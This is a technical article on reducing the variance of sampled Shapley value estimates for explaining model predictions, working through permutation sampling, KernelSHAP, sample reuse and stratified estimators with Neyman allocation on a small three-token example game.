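# Reducing the variance of sampled Shapley values with stratification, antithetic pairs and control variates

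## How Shapley values are sampled and where the variance comes from

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort among the participants. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, and machine learning researchers later adopted it to explain predictions, treating a model's inputs as the participants and giving each input a share of the model's output. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys these uses and restates the theorem behind the rule's popularity. Only the Shapley value meets four conditions at once: the shares add up to the whole, participants who always add the same amount get the same share, a participant who never adds anything gets zero, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each.

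Shapley values are defined over every subset of the inputs, and twenty inputs have about a million subsets. For a text of ordinary length, one has to sample subsets, so the estimates change from run to run. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured this variation by running a common estimator, KernelSHAP, several times on the same restaurant reviews to explain a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. With 200 samples per review, the token rankings from two runs had an average Spearman correlation of 0.16 (1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation). With 8,000 samples, it was still only 0.63. Because the model and reviews were the same in every run, the disagreement came from the sampling alone.

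### Players, coalitions and the value of a masked text

A player is whatever receives a share. In text, it is usually a token, a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit, though *TokenSHAP* (2024) also allows longer substrings of a prompt. A coalition is a subset of the players, with the rest removed or masked. The value function v assigns each coalition a number, usually the model's output on the remaining text. Each evaluation of v takes one model call, and the budget is the number of calls allowed for one explanation.

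*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove inputs, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise each input's influence. Using the Shapley value fixes only the third choice. The first two define v, and there is no agreed way to make either choice for text.

When a model's input is only word counts, a word can literally be removed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a mapping that sets the count of an absent word to zero. For models that read tokens in sequence, a filler usually replaces the word instead. Yang and colleagues insert the padding token and call this common practice; *TextGenSHAP* (2023) does the same. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) inserts a mask token and calls that the standard. The text masker in SHAP, the software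 library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, uses the tokenizer's mask token if there is one and "…" otherwise. It can also collapse a run of masked tokens into one, which is closer to deletion.

These choices change the value function v. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a model's output on 100 tokens of pure filler was 0.07 for mask tokens and 1.12 for padding. That output is the value of the empty coalition, so the total to divide among the tokens also depends on the filler. *SyntaxShap* (2024) found a milder effect when it compared cutting off attention to the absent tokens with replacing them by random ones. Faithfulness scores hardly changed for Mistral 7B, random tokens did slightly worse for GPT-2, and the ranking of explanation methods stayed the same. Papers disagree about whether masking takes the input out of distribution. *Evaluating and Explaining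 Prompt Sensitivity* holds that a mask token introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts, while *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) considers such inputs likely unless the model supports masking. The second view seems safer for a model trained without mask tokens. Sampling more coalitions only brings the estimate closer to the Shapley values of the chosen v, so it doesn't solve this problem.

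The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S without i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins. With n players and |S| members in S, the Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes:

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The same number has a second form. Let the players join one at a time in some order, record what i adds on arrival, and average over all n! orders:

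φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ over all orders of [ v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i) ]

Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* why the two formulas agree. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! ways, and the remaining players can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so the weight in the first formula is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

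A game small enough to solve by hand will serve for comparing the methods. It has three tokens, and xᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is absent:

v = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃

Token 1 alone is worth 2 and token 2 alone is worth 1. Together they bring 4 more, and token 3 matters only when both others are there, when it releases another 6. The full text has value 13. Here is what each token adds in each of the six orders:

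| Order of arrival | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The averages add up to 13, as they must. The formula for v also gives them directly, because the Shapley value splits each term equally among the tokens in it. Token 1, for example, gets 2 + 4/2 + 6/3.

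### Permutation sampling

The second form of the definition is an average over a finite but enormous set, as *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (2019) points out, so a random sample can estimate it. Permutation sampling does this directly. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Mann and Shapley, who applied it to electoral college voting in 1960, and cite Castro and colleagues (2009) for a more general analysis.

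The procedure draws one order at random, say 2, 3, 1. It evaluates the empty coalition, adds the tokens in that order, and calls the model after each addition. In the running game the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 13. The differences between consecutive values are the marginal contributions: 1 for token 2, 0 for token 3 and 12 for token 1. The procedure then draws a new order and repeats. After m orders, each token's estimate is the average of its m contributions.

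A walk through n tokens needs n + 1 values and gives one contribution for each token. Every walk includes the empty and the full coalition, so a program can store those two values and make only n − 1 new calls for each order after the first, or roughly n calls per order. Sampling each token's contribution separately would take two calls per token, or 2n in total. Mitchell and colleagues give this factor of two as the gain from reusing the previous value along the walk. The estimates also always add up to v(full) − v(empty), because the intermediate values cancel along each walk. If an order gives one token too much credit, it therefore gives the other tokens too little in total.

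### Variance, and what it costs to reduce it

Token 1's contribution in a random order is 2, 6, 2 or 12, depending on whether it joins the empty coalition, {2}, {3} or {2, 3}. These cases have probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The mean is 6 and the mean square is 56, so the variance σ² is 56 − 36 = 20. The variance is also 20 for token 2, and it is 8 for token 3.

All of this variance comes from interactions between tokens. Token 1 always adds 2. It adds 4 more if token 2 arrived earlier, which happens in half the orders, and a further 6 if both other tokens did, which happens in a third. The first bonus contributes 4 to the variance and the second contributes 8. Because the two tend to occur together, their covariance contributes the remaining 8. Without the two product terms in v, every order would give the same numbers, so a single walk would be exact. This is one reason the choice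 of output matters. *TextGenSHAP* lists both the probability of a generated text and its logarithm as candidate value functions. If tokens multiply the probability by fixed factors, the logarithm turns the products into sums and the sampling variance disappears.

For m independent orders the variance of the average is σ²/m, and the typical error, its square root, is σ/√m. Halving the error thus takes four times as many orders. In the running game, 20 orders leave token 1 with a standard error of 1, and it takes 80 to bring this down to 0.5 and 320 to reach 0.25. (With three tokens, eight calls would give the exact answer. The game is for arithmetic, and nobody would sample it.)

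Guaranteeing a small error with high probability takes more sampled orders than making the typical error small. Under the normal approximation, which underlies the bounds of Castro and colleagues, estimating token 1's value within 1 of the truth with 95% probability takes about 77 orders. Rozemberczki and colleagues also describe bounds by Maleki and colleagues (2013) that hold for any finite sample. Of these, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the contributions (here 10), requires 185 orders, and Chebyshev's, which uses only the variance, needs 400.

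Evaluating one order takes about n calls, so B calls cover B/n orders and give an estimate with a variance of about nσ²/B. For a text of 100 tokens, 2,000 calls cover only 20 orders, and the standard error is still 22% of σ. If a token matters only in combination with a few others, σ can easily exceed the token's Shapley value.

This is also why comparisons between methods need a carefully chosen unit of computation. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, object to counting marginal contributions, since some estimators never compute one. They count single evaluations of v instead. Counting samples can also mislead. Yang and colleagues report results for both permutation sampling and KernelSHAP with "25 samples", but a sample is a whole order for the first and a single coalition for the second. On the restaurant reviews,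 permutation sampling took 184 seconds per text and KernelSHAP took 2. A fairer comparison is with KernelSHAP at 8,000 samples, which took 123 seconds and reached a rank correlation of 0.63, against 0.84 for permutation sampling with 25 orders.

A fair comparison uses mean squared error (MSE) at an equal number of model calls. MSE is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true Shapley value, and it equals the variance plus the squared bias. Permutation sampling has no bias, so its MSE is σ²/m. MSE measures the size of the errors but not whether the tokens are ranked correctly. With 25 samples, the mean squared difference between Yang and colleagues' KernelSHAP runs rounded to 0.00, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.04. Anyone who only wants the top five tokens should therefore check the ranking as well.

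### Using every call for every player

In a walk, each intermediate model call helps estimate the values of only two players, the one just added and the one added next, which looks wasteful for a long text. Kolpaczki and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the Shapley value of i as a weighted average of v over the coalitions that contain i, minus a weighted average of v over those that do not. Every coalition either contains a given player or doesn't, so one call can update all n estimates. Wang and Jia named this principle maximum sample reuse in their work on the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all coalitions equally.

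Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, give the general form. Draw coalitions S with probabilities D(S), and for each player average

v(S) × wᵢ(S) / D(S)

where, for a coalition of size s, the weight wᵢ(S) is (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! if i is in S and −s!(n − s − 1)!/n! if it is not. The estimate is unbiased as long as every coalition that counts has a chance of coming up.

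The weakness of maximum sample reuse is its variance. Suppose that in the running game each draw picks one of the eight coalitions with equal probability. For token 1, a draw of the full text enters the average as 8 × 1/3 × 13, or 34.7, and a draw of {2, 3} enters as −2.7. The average over all eight is 6, the correct Shapley value, but the variance of a single draw is 131. With 60 calls, the MSE for token 1 is 2.2. Permutation sampling uses three calls per order, so the same 60 calls cover 20 orders and give an MSE of 1.

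Adding 10 to the value of every coalition leaves all marginal contributions unchanged, so the Shapley values and the variance of permutation sampling stay the same. The variance of a single draw under maximum sample reuse, however, rises from 131 to 904. A marginal contribution subtracts v(S) from v(S ∪ {i}) before any averaging, so whatever the two values have in common cancels within each draw. Maximum sample reuse takes the two values from different draws, so their common part cancels only on average, over many draws. More generally, according to Witter and colleagues, the variance of estimators that average marginal contributions depends on the squared differences [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]², while the variance of maximum sample reuse depends on the squared values v(S)², which are usually much larger.

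Subtracting the value of the empty coalition from all the others is therefore an easy precaution. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a worked example from another software library, shapiq, normalises its sentiment score this way. The subtraction does not remove the problem, because in a long text the value of a large coalition is still much larger than what one token adds to it. However, a walk takes more evaluations as the number of tokens grows. For the same number of evaluations, reuse gives lower variance than walks when the variance of one of its draws is less than n times the variance of one marginal contribution. In the running game it does not, because the variance of one draw is 131 and n times the variance of one marginal contribution is 60. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) similarly notes that, when there are few players, sampling the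 marginal contribution directly gives considerably lower variance than a related estimator that reuses samples across players.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, also uses each call for all players, but it gets there by regression. It approximates v by a sum β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ and chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error over coalitions. A coalition of size s has the weight

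(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which means in practice that the fit must match these two values exactly. With this weighting and all 2ⁿ coalitions, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

In the running game, which has three tokens, the six coalitions of one or two tokens all have the same weight, and the coefficients must add up to 13. The fit for a pair is therefore 13 minus the coefficient of the missing token, so β₁ appears in only two squared errors, those for {1} and {2, 3}. The first is smallest at β₁ = v({1}) = 2 and the second at β₁ = 13 − v({2, 3}) = 12, so their sum is smallest at the midpoint, 7. The same reasoning gives 6 for token 2 and 3 for token 3. These add up to 16, which is 3 too many, and subtracting 1 from each gives 6, 5 and 2.

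For longer texts, KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to their weights and fits the regression only to those. The variance then comes from which coalitions are drawn. A sample with only the three single tokens, once each, would give 5.3, 4.3 and 3.3, while one with only the three pairs would give 6.7, 5.7 and 0.7. A constant added to every value no longer adds error, because the intercept absorbs it, and an additive v gives no error once the sample is large enough to determine the coefficients. The remaining error depends on how far v is from additive.

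Fitting to a sample can introduce bias. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, checked this on a prediction from census data, with 250 runs of the original estimator and of an unbiased variant they derived. Variance made up nearly all the error in both, and the original's variance was clearly lower, so they recommend the original even though it has not been proved unbiased. The evidence mostly favours KernelSHAP over permutation sampling. Witter and colleagues ran the SHAP library's versions of both on eight tabular datasets with 40 calls per player. The mean relative squared error was 0.0015 for permutation sampling and 0.0009 for KernelSHAP, but on the breast cancer data permutation sampling had the lower error, at 0.0011 against 0.0023.

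The error of all these estimators shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so variance reduction methods aim to reduce the constant that multiplies this rate. Stratification divides the coalitions or contributions into groups with little internal variation and samples each group separately. Under Neyman allocation, more variable groups get more samples. Antithetic pairs combine samples whose errors tend to cancel, such as an order and its reverse. The control variate method measures the error in a second quantity with a known mean on the same samples, then uses that error to correct the estimate.

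## Stratified sampling by position with Neyman allocation

In the running game, token 1 adds 2 whenever it comes first in the order and 12 whenever it comes last. Its contribution varies only in second place, where it is 6 after token 2 and 2 after token 3. In permutation sampling, the number of times the token lands in each place is random, so a run that puts it last too often overestimates its value. A stratified sampler takes a fixed number of draws with the token in each place.

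*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) proposed stratified sampling for Shapley values, with one stratum for each size of coalition that a player can join. *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling* (Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, 2017) refined the method, with one stratum for each pair of a player and a position, or n² strata in a game with n players. To draw from the stratum "token i in position l", the sampler picks l − 1 of the other tokens at random and measures what token i adds to them. All positions are equally likely in a random order, so the estimate for a token is the plain average of its n position means.

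### The variance that fixed positions remove

Let μⱼ be the mean of a token's contributions in position j and σⱼ their standard deviation. The total variance σ² of the token's contributions then splits into two parts:

σ² = average of σⱼ² over the positions + variance of the means μⱼ

Under permutation sampling, both parts contribute to the error. Drawing the same number of samples for every position removes the second part, because each position mean then has equal weight in the estimate. With N sampled contributions, the variance of the estimate falls from σ²/N to 1/N times the average σⱼ². *Compensating Demand Response Participants Via Their Shapley Values* (O'Brien, El Gamal and Rajagopal, 2014) derives both formulas for a scheme that pays electricity customers to cut their load.

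In the running game nearly all the variance lies between the positions:

| Position of the token | Token 1 adds | Token 2 adds | Token 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 6 or 2 | 5 or 1 | 0 |
| Third | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Variance between position means | 18.7 | 18.7 | 8 |
| Average variance within positions | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |

The position means of token 1 are 2, 4 and 12. Only the second position has any variance within it, which is 4, so the average over the three positions is 4/3. Stratifying by position therefore reduces the variance from 20 to 4/3. For token 3 it removes all the variance, so one draw from each position gives the exact Shapley value.

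### How many draws each position should get

Equal shares waste draws on positions where the contribution hardly varies. If position j gets Nⱼ draws, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n²) × Σ σⱼ² / Nⱼ

One more draw from position j lowers this by roughly σⱼ²/(n²Nⱼ²). As long as that saving is larger for one position than for another, moving a draw between them helps. At the minimum the saving is the same everywhere, which means that σⱼ/Nⱼ is the same everywhere, so the number of draws has to be proportional to the standard deviation. This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. (In general each stratum's weight also enters, but here all positions weigh 1/n.)

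Putting these numbers back into the formula gives a variance of (average of σⱼ)²/N, compared with (average of σⱼ²)/N for equal shares. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance of the σⱼ, so

Neyman variance / equal-share variance = 1 / (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the σⱼ divided by their average. If all positions are equally variable, CV is 0 and allocation gains nothing. O'Brien and colleagues print the ratio as one plus a variance term, which would make the optimal allocation worse than equal shares. Their own formulas for the two variances lead to the version above.

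For token 1 the standard deviations are 0, 2 and 0, so CV² is 2 and Neyman allocation cuts the variance to a third of the equal-share figure. The formula puts every draw in the second position, but the first and third positions still need one draw each. One is enough because each of those positions holds a single coalition. With 60 model calls for the whole game and two calls per contribution, each token gets ten contributions. Splitting token 1's ten as 3, 4 and 3 gives a variance of 0.11, while 1, 8 and 1 gives 0.056. Permutation sampling with the same 60 calls had a variance of 1.

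Maleki and colleagues derive a different rule because they minimise the sum of worst-case error bounds over the strata, whereas Neyman allocation minimises the sum of variances. They assume that a coalition's value lies between two multiples of its size, so the range of a player's contributions to coalitions of size k is at most a constant times k + 1. Minimising Σ (k + 1)/√mₖ instead of Σ (k + 1)²/mₖ gives draws proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3), which is a flatter allocation than the draws proportional to k + 1 that Neyman's rule would give for the same ranges.

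They also state that their bound is tighter than the one for simple random sampling once a player has more than (n + 1)²/4 samples. The last step of their argument replaces (Σ (k + 1)^(2/3))^(3/2) by the supposedly larger Σ (k + 1), but for two players the first expression is 4.2 and the second is 3. The inequality is missing a factor of √n. The bound they use for simple sampling also doesn't shrink as samples are added, though by Hoeffding's inequality it should. These errors don't affect the allocation rule, but the threshold shouldn't be used to decide when to stratify.

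### The two-stage algorithm

Nobody knows the σⱼ beforehand, so the sampler has to estimate them from the same budget. Han, Morstyn and McCulloch (2019), in *Estimation of the Shapley Value of a Peer-to-Peer Energy Sharing Game*, describe how Castro's two-stage algorithm does this:

1. Spend half the samples evenly over all n² strata and compute the sample variance in each.
2. Allocate the other half according to these variances.
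3. Average all the samples from both stages within each stratum, and average the strata for each player.

Han and colleagues improve the method for the first and last few positions, which have so few coalitions that an even share of the samples can outnumber them. When it does, they evaluate each coalition once, which gives the exact mean, and move the leftover samples to the second stage.

It is not entirely clear which allocation rule step 2 uses. Castro Cantalejo and colleagues call their method "optimum allocation", the textbook name for allocation by standard deviation, but Han and colleagues describe the second stage as proportional to the sample variances. The derivation above supports the standard deviation. Allocation by variance gives the high-variance strata so many samples that it loses the whole gain over equal shares. If Nⱼ is proportional to σⱼ², every term σⱼ²/Nⱼ in the variance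 formula is the same, and the total exactly equals that of equal shares (as long as no σⱼ is zero).

Allocating by variance instead of standard deviation does little harm in the two-stage algorithm, because the first stage already spreads half the samples evenly. Take two strata with standard deviations 1 and 3. Equal allocation and allocation by variance both give a variance of 5/N, while Neyman allocation gives 4/N. Allocating half the samples equally and half by variance, as the two-stage algorithm would, gives 4.05/N. The algorithm would therefore work nearly as well under either reading, but anyone who drops the first stage should use the standard deviation.

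Castro Cantalejo and colleagues report gains from stratification of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. Whether that is enough depends on how much computation each contribution takes.

### Two calls per contribution

A permutation walk reuses each value and so costs about one call per contribution. A stratified draw has no earlier value to reuse, so it needs two calls. At an equal number of calls the stratified sampler has half as many contributions, and its variance is

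2 × (average of σⱼ²) / B

where B is the number of calls per token, against σ²/B for permutation walks. Stratification must therefore remove more than half the variance just to break even.

If Castro's average reduction of 30% refers to variance for the same number of contributions, 70% of the variance remains. Doubling that gives 140%, so permutation walks would have been the better choice in the average game. In the best case, with 80% removed, stratification would still have the lower variance by a factor of 2.5. If the 30% refers to the typical error, the variance falls by 51% before doubling, and the two methods are about equal on average.

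Mitchell and colleagues independently tested Castro's method on gradient-boosted decision trees for tabular data, where they could compute exact Shapley values. They measured the sampling budget in marginal contributions rather than model calls, which favors the stratified sampler by up to a factor of two. Even so, pairs of reversed permutations had the lowest error on every dataset. They omitted stratified sampling on the two widest datasets, with 90 and 107 features, because it needs at least two samples in each of the n² strata. For 107 features, that is 22,898 contributions before Neyman allocation can begin.

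With separate draws, the estimates also no longer add up to v(full) − v(empty), as they do with walks. O'Brien and colleagues correct this by subtracting the discrepancy from the players' estimates in proportion to each estimate's variance. This can also lower the variance. In the running game, token 3's estimate is exact and needs no correction, while tokens 1 and 2 share the discrepancy equally, which halves the variance of each.

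### Longer texts

The three-token game makes stratification look better than it is, because with three tokens the position almost determines the coalition. Suppose the text has another 125 tokens that do nothing. The Shapley values and σ² stay the same, since only the relative order of the original three matters. Permutation sampling therefore needs the same number of orders as before, though each order is longer. But a token in the middle of the order now has 63 or 64 tokens before it, and we can't tell from this number whether token 2 is among them.

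If q is the fraction of the other tokens that have already arrived, the mean contribution of token 1 is about 2 + 4q + 6q². It still runs from 2 to 12, but the position means now account for only 8.7 of the variance of 20, or 43%, compared with 93% in the short game. This is below break-even, so at an equal number of calls, equal shares would give about 13% more variance than permutation walks. Even a perfect Neyman allocation, with the standard deviations known without any extra calls, would only match the variance of permutation walks.

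The same calculation works for any token whose interactions are all pairwise. Suppose partner j changes the token's contribution by cⱼ when present. In a long text each partner is present with probability q, so the variance of the position means is about (Σ cⱼ)²/12, and the average variance within positions is about Σ cⱼ²/6. Stratification therefore removes a third of the variance with one partner, and more than half with three or more equally strong partners whose effects have the same sign. Neyman allocation saves only 8% over equal shares for 128 tokens, because the standard deviation within positions is proportional to √(q(1 − q)) and its CV² is about 0.09.

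Stratifying by position therefore helps more when a player's contribution depends on how many others are present than when it depends on which ones, because position captures only the number. In a text, a word's contribution seems to depend mostly on which other words are present. For example, "not" changes the effect of the word it negates, while thirty other words in between change very little.

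When partners push in opposite directions, the position means can be identical. In the game

v = 3x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₃

token 1 adds nothing in first position, 3 or −3 in second position, and nothing in third, where the two effects cancel. Every position mean is 0. The variance of token 1 is 3, all of it within positions, and equal shares remove none of it. Neyman allocation still cuts it to a third, since only the second position varies, and after doubling for the extra calls the variance is two thirds of that of permutation walks. However, this depends on the game being tiny. With 125 irrelevant tokens added, allocation saves only the 8% just mentioned, and stratification ends up with 1.8 times the variance of permutation walks for the same calls.

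### What the pilot costs

Estimating a standard deviation takes at least two samples. The first and last positions don't need an estimate because each contains a single coalition, which leaves n − 2 positions for each of n tokens. At two samples per position and two calls per sample, the pilot takes 4n(n − 2) calls. For 128 tokens that is about 64,500 calls, enough for about 508 full permutations. Permutation sampling with that many permutations would estimate token 1's value in the padded game with a standard error of 0.2.

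One good argument for accepting this extra computation rests more on the strata for players than on those for positions. In a long text, many tokens may each add nearly the same amount wherever they come. A permutation walk has to keep evaluating them, while a stratified sampler can stop sampling them after the pilot. If only 10 of 128 tokens interact with anything, each of them could get almost thirteen times as many of the remaining samples as under an even split, which easily outweighs the factor of two. The break-even rule above assumes that every token gets the same number of samples, so it is too pessimistic in such a case.

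But a pilot of two samples is a poor way to find those tokens. Suppose a token adds 10 to one coalition in ten at some position and 0 to the rest, so the position mean is 1. Both samples miss the effect 81% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then 0, so the second stage draws no more samples there and the estimate stays at 0. In another 1% of cases both samples hit, the estimated standard deviation is again 0, and the estimate stays at 10. The second stage corrects the mean towards 1 only in the remaining 18%. If the second stage is large, the estimate averages about 0.28 over many runs. Reusing the pilot samples therefore biases the two-stage estimate, and the bias is worst for the rare, strong effects that cause the variance.

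### Doing without a separate pilot

O'Brien and colleagues replace the two stages with a gradual change. At each step, their sampler draws a position at random from a mix of the uniform distribution and the current estimate of the Neyman allocation. The weight on the uniform distribution starts at 1 and declines as the standard deviation estimates improve. Until that weight reaches zero, a position with an estimated standard deviation of 0 can still be drawn again.

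Burgess and Chapman (2021) choose each new sample to shrink an error bound. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the bound as a concentration inequality that Burgess and Chapman derived for stratified Shapley estimates and that uses the sample variances. Such bounds, called empirical Bernstein bounds, usually have one term for the sample variance and another that depends on the range of the data and shrinks as samples accumulate. A stratum with two identical samples therefore keeps a wide bound and remains a candidate for more, which addresses the problem of the missed effect. Wu and colleagues object that the continual updating adds computation. That objection seems weak when each evaluation means running a large model, because the updates take almost no computation by comparison. The number of strata is a bigger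 obstacle, since a 128-token text still has 16,384 of them and each needs at least one sample.

Wu and colleagues choose the allocation from theory instead of estimating the variance within each stratum. They value training data, so the players are data points, and one evaluation means training a model on a subset and measuring its accuracy. Adding a data point usually matters less to a model that already has many. For common learning algorithms, theoretical bounds on this effect are on the order of 1/(k + 1) for a subset of size k. Wu and colleagues therefore fix the number of samples for each size in advance, in proportion to (k + 1)^a, and recommend a between −1 and −1/2.

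Their main comparison uses logistic regression on nine datasets, with 100 data points, 150 samples and 30 repetitions. These are the variances for four of the datasets, in millionths:

| Dataset | Permutation sampling | Equal shares | Shares proportional to 1/(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 78.83 | 4.92 | 1.84 |
| Cpu | 70.36 | 4.05 | 1.97 |
| Pol | 59.15 | 2.36 | 1.73 |
| Creditcard | 55.42 | 2.31 | 2.55 |

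Across all nine, equal shares reduce the variance by a factor of 16 to 25 for the same number of samples, or 8 to 12.5 for the same number of model calls. The allocation rule lowers it by a further factor of 2.7 at best, and on the credit card data it does slightly worse than equal shares. These results come from the favourable situation described above, in which the contribution depends mainly on how many others are present.

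The rule doesn't apply to text. Maleki's rule gives more samples to large coalitions and Wu's gives more to small ones, each because of its own assumption about v, and there is no comparable theory for a masked prompt. Unequal shares can also increase the variance. If the standard deviations in a 128-token text are equal at all positions, or symmetric around the middle as with the single partners above, shares proportional to 1/(k + 1) give 2.7 times the variance of equal shares. Equal shares are therefore safer when nothing is known about v.

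### Strata from the structure of the data

The number of players present is often too crude a guide, so strata can also record which kinds of players are present. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (Alizad and Milani, 2025) does this for database queries that join several tables. The players are rows, and the value function is the query result. An order contributes nothing to a revenue total unless the matching customer and at least one matching item are also present. Many coalitions of a given size contain plenty of items but no customer, so stratifying by size alone mixes informative coalitions with uninformative ones. The paper therefore defines a stratum by how many rows the coalition takes from each table. After a first pass over all strata, an adaptive version reallocates samples in cycles by estimated standard deviation, with a small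 minimum for every stratum.

They tested both versions on queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. In one setting with 27 rows, where the exact calculation took about six hours, the adaptive version had a relative error of at most 2.7% with 1,000 samples. The version without adaptation was still 41% off after 100,000 samples, and adaptive allocation over coalition sizes was 48% off. So most of the improvement came from combining the finer strata with adaptive allocation.

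The size of that gap calls for some caution. In all five harder settings, the estimates of the three competing methods lie below the true value at every budget, whereas unbiased estimates would fall on both sides. This is probably because the non-adaptive version gives each stratum samples in proportion to the number of coalitions in it. The smallest and largest coalitions are few, so they get almost no samples, although every coalition size has the same weight in the Shapley value. Giving each stratum the same number of samples would have made a stronger competitor. Alizad and Milani also left permutation sampling out of the experiments because they considered it less accurate. In one of the easier settings, with 14 rows, 100,000 samples far exceed the 16,384 possible coalitions.

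For text, the counterpart of a table might be a sentence or a clause. The number of strata grows quickly. With eight sentences of 16 tokens, counting the tokens present in each sentence gives over six billion strata for a single token. Alizad and Milani suggest merging counts into a few bins for the same reason. Recording only whether more or less than half of each sentence is present would still leave 256 strata, twice as many as there are positions. The most effective strata for a token are based on the tokens it actually interacts with. In v = 3x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₃, four strata, one for each combination of tokens 2 and 3 being present or absent, leave token 1 with no variance in a text of any length, but the sampler has to know beforehand that token 1 interacts with those two.

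## Stratified estimators that reuse every model call

Stratifying by position takes many model calls because each draw provides a sample for only one token in one position. Maximum sample reuse uses every call for every token, but any component shared by the values of different coalitions adds to its error. The estimators in this section combine stratification with sample reuse. Most of them sort coalitions by size, so that each call adds a sample to one stratum of every token.

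### Differences between a coalition and its complement

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sampling Approaches to Shapley Value Approximation*, start from the difference between the value of a coalition and the value of everything it leaves out:

CC(S) = v(S) − v(N \ S)

The complementary contribution of a coalition S is the difference v(S) − v(N \ S), where N is the set of all n players. If S has s members, including player i, then v(S) enters the Shapley value of i with weight (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!. The complement has n − s members and does not include i, and its value enters with the same weight and a minus sign. We can therefore compute the Shapley value of i by averaging the complementary contributions of all coalitions that contain i, first within each size and then over the sizes from 1 to n.

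The running game has four such pairs:

| Coalition and complement | Values | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} and the empty coalition | 13 and 0 | 13 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 7 and 0 | 7 |
| {1, 3} and {2} | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 2 and 1 | 1 |

Token 1 has a difference of 1 at size one, 7 and 1 at size two, and 13 at size three. The means are 1, 4 and 13, and their average is 6. The sign changes for a token in the complement, so token 3 has differences of −7 at size one, 1 and −1 at size two, and 13 at size three. Its means are −7, 0 and 13, and their average is 2. Each pair takes two calls and adds a sample for all three tokens. A constant added to v cancels within each pair.

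The basic algorithm draws a size between 1 and n at random, then a random coalition of that size. This leaves some strata nearly empty. Out of m pairs, only about 2m/n² have a given token as the sole member of the coalition or its complement, which is one pair in 8,192 for a 128-token text. Zhang and colleagues' proof that the estimate is unbiased requires at least one sample in every stratum. Evaluating each single token and its complement once would fill the emptiest strata with 2n model calls.

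### Allocating pairs

Because a pair serves every token, the sampler can't give one token more samples than another. It can only choose how many pairs of each size to draw. Zhang and colleagues minimise the summed variance of all the estimates, which makes the number of pairs whose larger side has j members proportional to

√( Σᵢ [ σ²ᵢ,ⱼ / j + σ²ᵢ,ₙ₋ⱼ / (n − j) ] )

where σ²ᵢ,ⱼ is the variance of the complementary contributions of size-j coalitions that contain i. The divisions by j and n − j are there because a token is more likely to be on the larger side, so its strata for small coalitions get fewer samples. This is Neyman's rule with about n/2 quantities to choose instead of n². A first stage draws pairs until every stratum has at least two samples, or more if the budget is large. The second stage distributes the remaining pairs by the formula.

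Their other allocation rule gives every stratum an empirical Bernstein bound, as Burgess and Chapman did for marginal contributions. At each step the algorithm picks the pair whose strata have the largest sum of bounds over all tokens. Comparing all 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs would be infeasible, but for a fixed size, the best pair has on its smaller side the tokens whose bound there is largest relative to their bound on the other side. The search therefore takes on the order of n² steps. But the chosen coalition is no longer a random one of its size, so the proof of unbiasedness for the basic version doesn't apply.

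The tests covered a voting game with 51 players, two cost-sharing games with 100 players each, and the valuation of 600 training points for a classifier. All three versions had clearly lower errors than permutation sampling and the stratified methods of Castro and Maleki. The Bernstein version was best with few samples, but the Neyman version was better in some cases with more samples. With 5,000 samples per player, the Neyman version had an average relative error of roughly 2.3% and 1.3% on the cost-sharing games and 4.5% on the data valuation. This took half a million samples for 100 players and three million for 600, far more than anyone would use to explain a prompt.

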